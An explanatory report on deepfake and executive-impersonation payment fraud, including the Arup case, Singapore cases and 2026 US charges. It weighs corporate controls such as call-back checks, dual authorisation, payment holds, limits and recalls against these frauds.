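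Dual authorisation requires one person to prepare a payment and a second, independent person to approve it. It works well against a dishonest employee or a typing error, because the second person has no part in either. It helps against executive impersonation fraud only if the second person checks something the first did not. An approver who sees only a signed form and a colleague's assurance that the chief financial officer ordered the payment has no independent evidence, because both could originate with the same fraudster.

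A forged approval or a second deceived colleague would defeat an ordinary two-person approval rule. A stronger version requires the approver to telephone the requester separately, so the fraudster has to get past both people and the call.

A demand for secrecy can undo both controls. Banning confidential payments would be impractical because companies have real secrets, such as planned takeovers. But they can require every check even when a payment is confidential, and name in advance a few senior people whom staff may always consult. An employee could then tell a supposed chief financial officer that company rules require the check, which is easier than telling a superior that he might be an impostor. The mention of secrecy made the Arup employee suspicious from the start, and under such a rule the employee could have raised that suspicion with one of the named people.

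### Delays, limits and recalls

Other controls are meant to reduce the loss if a false request gets through. A delay on payments to new payees holds the money for a day or more after someone adds an unfamiliar account. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check the request, because the payment goes out when the delay ends. If the Arup employee contacted headquarters a week after the transfers, as The Standard reported, a one-day hold would have saved nothing unless the rules also required a call-back during that day.

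A cumulative limit applies to the total of linked transfers, so it catches a large sum that fraudsters have split into smaller ones. Deciding which transfers are linked is difficult because payment software records amounts and account numbers, but the only record of a payment's purpose is what the employee enters. A company could use a rougher measure, such as the total sent in a week to accounts it had never paid before. The Arup payments would probably have stood out by that measure.

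Bank alerts like Hong Kong's work only for accounts already under suspicion. After the payment, the remaining option is a recall, in which the victim tells the bank, and the bank asks the receiving bank or the police to freeze the money before the criminals move it.

Recalling a payment can work surprisingly well. In April 2026 a commodity trading firm in Singapore sent US$6.6 million to an account in Oman after receiving an email from an address that differed from its supplier's by two transposed letters. The real supplier exposed the fraud the next day, and police and banks recovered all the money, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026). The petrochemical company learned of its mistake only on 26 October, 13 days after it paid. Its money could still be recovered, which the Singapore Police Force's *USD 12.8 Million Recovered From Business Email Compromise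 Scam* (2026) credits to cooperation with the bank OCBC and the Cambodian police.

In the Singapore deepfake case of March 2025, the victim became suspicious when the scammer asked for another US$1.4 million. He alerted his bank, HSBC, on 27 March, and Hong Kong police had withheld the money there by the next day (Singapore Police Force, 2025).

Police publicise their successes, so these cases give too hopeful a picture. Police recovered the Oman payment during a two-month international operation that covered scams with losses of about US$752 million. The participating forces seized about US$161 million, equal to 21% of the losses. That is roughly double the share intercepted in the network's first joint operation in 2025, but a company that relied on recalling payments would still expect to lose most of the stolen money.

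### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, because the police gave only totals for Arup's payments.

Suppose an employee sends HK$200 million in 15 equal transfers of about HK$13.3 million, three a day from Monday to Friday. The transfers rotate among five new accounts, so each account receives three payments, the first by Tuesday. When a control leads to a genuine check, the payments stop, but the money already sent is lost unless it can be recalled. For recalls, assume the criminals leave money in each account for one working day and the police freeze whatever is still there.

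| Control | When the fraud stops | Loss (HK$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back check before the first payment | Before transfer 1 | 0 |
| Dual authorisation, approver contacts the requester separately | Before transfer 1 | 0 |
| Dual authorisation, approver accepts a forged form | Never | 200 |
| One-day hold on new accounts, with a call-back during the hold | Before any money leaves | 0 |
| One-day hold on new accounts, with no check | Never | 200 |
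| Limit of HK$15 million per transfer | Never | 200 |
| Weekly limit of HK$30 million per account | Before transfer 11 | 133.3 |
| Weekly limit of HK$30 million for all new accounts together | Before transfer 3 | 26.7 |
| Bank warning about the fourth account | Before transfer 4 | 40 |
| Recall on Friday evening | After transfer 15 | 160 |
| Recall a week later | After transfer 15 | 200 |

A separate weekly limit for each account allows five times the loss of a joint weekly limit set at the same figure. With separate limits, the fraudsters can get two payments into each of the five accounts before any account reaches its limit, whereas with a joint limit the third payment triggers a check, whichever account it goes to. A limit on single transfers is weaker still, because the fraudsters can choose amounts below it.

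The results depend on the assumptions, particularly about what happens when a control stops a payment. If the employee can lift the limit by uploading another signed form, the fraudsters will supply one and the loss returns to HK$200 million. The loss also returns to that amount if the employee dismisses the bank's warning because the supposed chief financial officer has an explanation for it. Delays, limits and warnings therefore need to be combined with a call-back check.

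### Spotting the fake or securing the payment

People who draw lessons from the case disagree about whether companies should concentrate on recognising deepfakes or on making payments safe even if nobody recognises them. The advice that Hong Kong police gave after the fraud does some of both. Besides the test of asking a caller to turn their head, the Hong Kong government listed three precautions in the June 2024 reply:

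- Use the conversation itself to test whether the person is genuine.
- Telephone to verify when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording.
- Avoid video calls from unknown people, and if in doubt use Scameter or ring the police helpline, 18222.

The police meant their telephoning advice for families, but finance departments need it most. It amounts to a call-back check, which works whether the request came from a recording, a live impostor or an ordinary email.

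An unexpected question, such as "Which office were you in last Thursday?", is a very good test for a pre-recorded deepfake, because a recording cannot answer it. A fraudster might have a few spare clips ready, perhaps one in which the speaker blames a bad connection, but would probably have no suitable clip for a second question.

In a live face swap, a real person hears the employee's question and can answer, bluff or take offence, so the test depends on what the impostor knows. A question about the company's latest results would be useless because anyone could look up the answer, but one about a private conversation might work. Even then, the employee would have to judge a vague reply from someone who appears to be a senior manager, which is difficult because real managers forget things too.

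The head-turning test has a similar weakness because it relies on faults in the software that developers are trying to remove, so advice that worked in 2024 may not work for long. A phone call to a known number does not depend on picture quality.

Criminals can also use a live face swap at work to impersonate just one person. Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud* describes US charges over an alleged US$20 million fraud at Telekom Malaysia. Managers there allegedly recruited an impostor to take part in an exit interview as an employee who had left years earlier. When the human resources representative asked for a video call, the managers allegedly bought the impostor a better laptop and used a program to put the former employee's face over his. The request for video was a sensible check, and according to the blog, the fraud began to unravel with that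 call despite the face swap.

The Telekom Malaysia case also supports the use of detection. An exit interview involves no payment, so payment controls would not have applied. They also would not protect a company from an impostor in a job interview, or from one who asks for plans or passwords on a call.

For payments, though, one disadvantage of relying on detection is that the people on a call are poorly placed to judge whether it is real. The Arup employee was already suspicious and still accepted the faces, and the employee in the May 2024 case watched a fake for nearly half an hour. These two successful frauds show that neither suspicion nor a long look is a reliable safeguard. They do not show how often people are fooled, because staff who notice a fake and hang up rarely make the news.

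Software could check video calls for deepfakes instead, but fakes are so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company holds 10,000 video calls and one is fake. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would probably catch it, but would also raise about 100 false alarms. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. If the company checked only calls that led to a request for money, and one in 100 of those were fake, it would get about one false alarm for each fake caught. Even a good detector is therefore most useful as an addition to a payment check, where an alarm can prompt a telephone call.

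### Later frauds with and without deepfakes

Two later cases help show how far these lessons apply beyond Arup. On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of impersonating chief executives and lawyers to defraud companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the sum at US$129 million in its title and at "more than $100 million" in its text. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September. Extradition requests are pending, and the charges are unproven.

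*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the alleged method. Someone posing as the chief executive would ask an employee, usually in accounts, for help with a confidential transaction. The employee would then contact a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm working on the deal and told the employee where to wire the money. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", for persuading victims not to talk to their colleagues.

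If the allegations are true, the group gave its victims a false call-back check. An employee who rang the lawyer might have felt that a respectable outsider had confirmed the deal. The employee could have guarded against this by finding the law firm's number independently or by ringing the real chief executive. The script was meant to defeat the other obvious safeguard, talking to a colleague.

It is hard to tell how much the technology contributed. Prosecutors allege that the group imitated "voices and/or images", so some calls may have had no video. Press reports, including ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), call the technology artificial intelligence. The prosecutors' release uses the unusual term "super intelligence" and names no tools, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes. A cloned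 voice would help someone pose as a chief executive whom the employee knew, but it would add little when posing as an outside lawyer whom the employee had never met. The lawyer's role needed someone who could hold a conversation, so an unexpected question would have been a much weaker test than at Arup.

The second case took place in Singapore in April 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) retold it in October. According to the police account of *Operation Frontier+ III*, a company's chief executive received a WhatsApp call on 9 April from someone posing as the chairman of its headquarters. The caller told him to take charge of an acquisition, and the chief executive had the chief financial officer arrange the funding. Between 13 and 17 April the company sent US$36.3 million to two accounts at a Singapore bank, about three-quarters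 of it from a subsidiary in Luxembourg. The chief executive discovered the fraud on 17 April, when he asked the real chairman about the acquisition.

The police do not mention a deepfake, cloned voice or other synthetic media, or say whether the call included video. They had described a deepfake in the March 2025 case, so they would probably have mentioned one here if they had known of it. The caller could still have used a cloned voice that nobody recorded or recognised.

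Apart from the video meeting, the fraud closely resembled Arup's. A supposed superior at headquarters described a deal, the victim made large payments over several days, and contact with the real headquarters ended it. The loss exceeded Arup's by more than US$10 million. Two senior executives took part in the payments, but the second apparently relied on what the first had heard. Dual authorisation can fail this way without any forgery. A call to the chairman on 9 April would have come four days before the first transfer. A one-week hold on the new accounts would also have kept the money in place until the chief executive made his call.

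Police seized US$9.7 million in Singapore and more than US$11.1 million in Hong Kong bank accounts and associated cryptocurrency wallets, together about 57% of the total. They also arrested two Singaporeans who had helped open a corporate account for the stolen money.

Some fraudsters use only text, without even a faked voice. *'Do it now'* (Chua, 2026) reports that scammers posing as a company's chairman in a Microsoft Teams chat nearly obtained S$120,000. Singapore police recorded 262 cases of business email compromise in the first half of 2026, up from 156 a year earlier. Many of these presumably needed only a plausible message.

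A fraud as large as the one against Arup can succeed without a deepfake, but the deepfake may have been decisive there, because the employee already suspected phishing and a second email might well have failed. Where staff accept a video call as adequate confirmation, a deepfake defeats the last check before payment. If the rules also require a call to a known number, even a perfect deepfake is not enough, because the fraudster cannot answer that phone.
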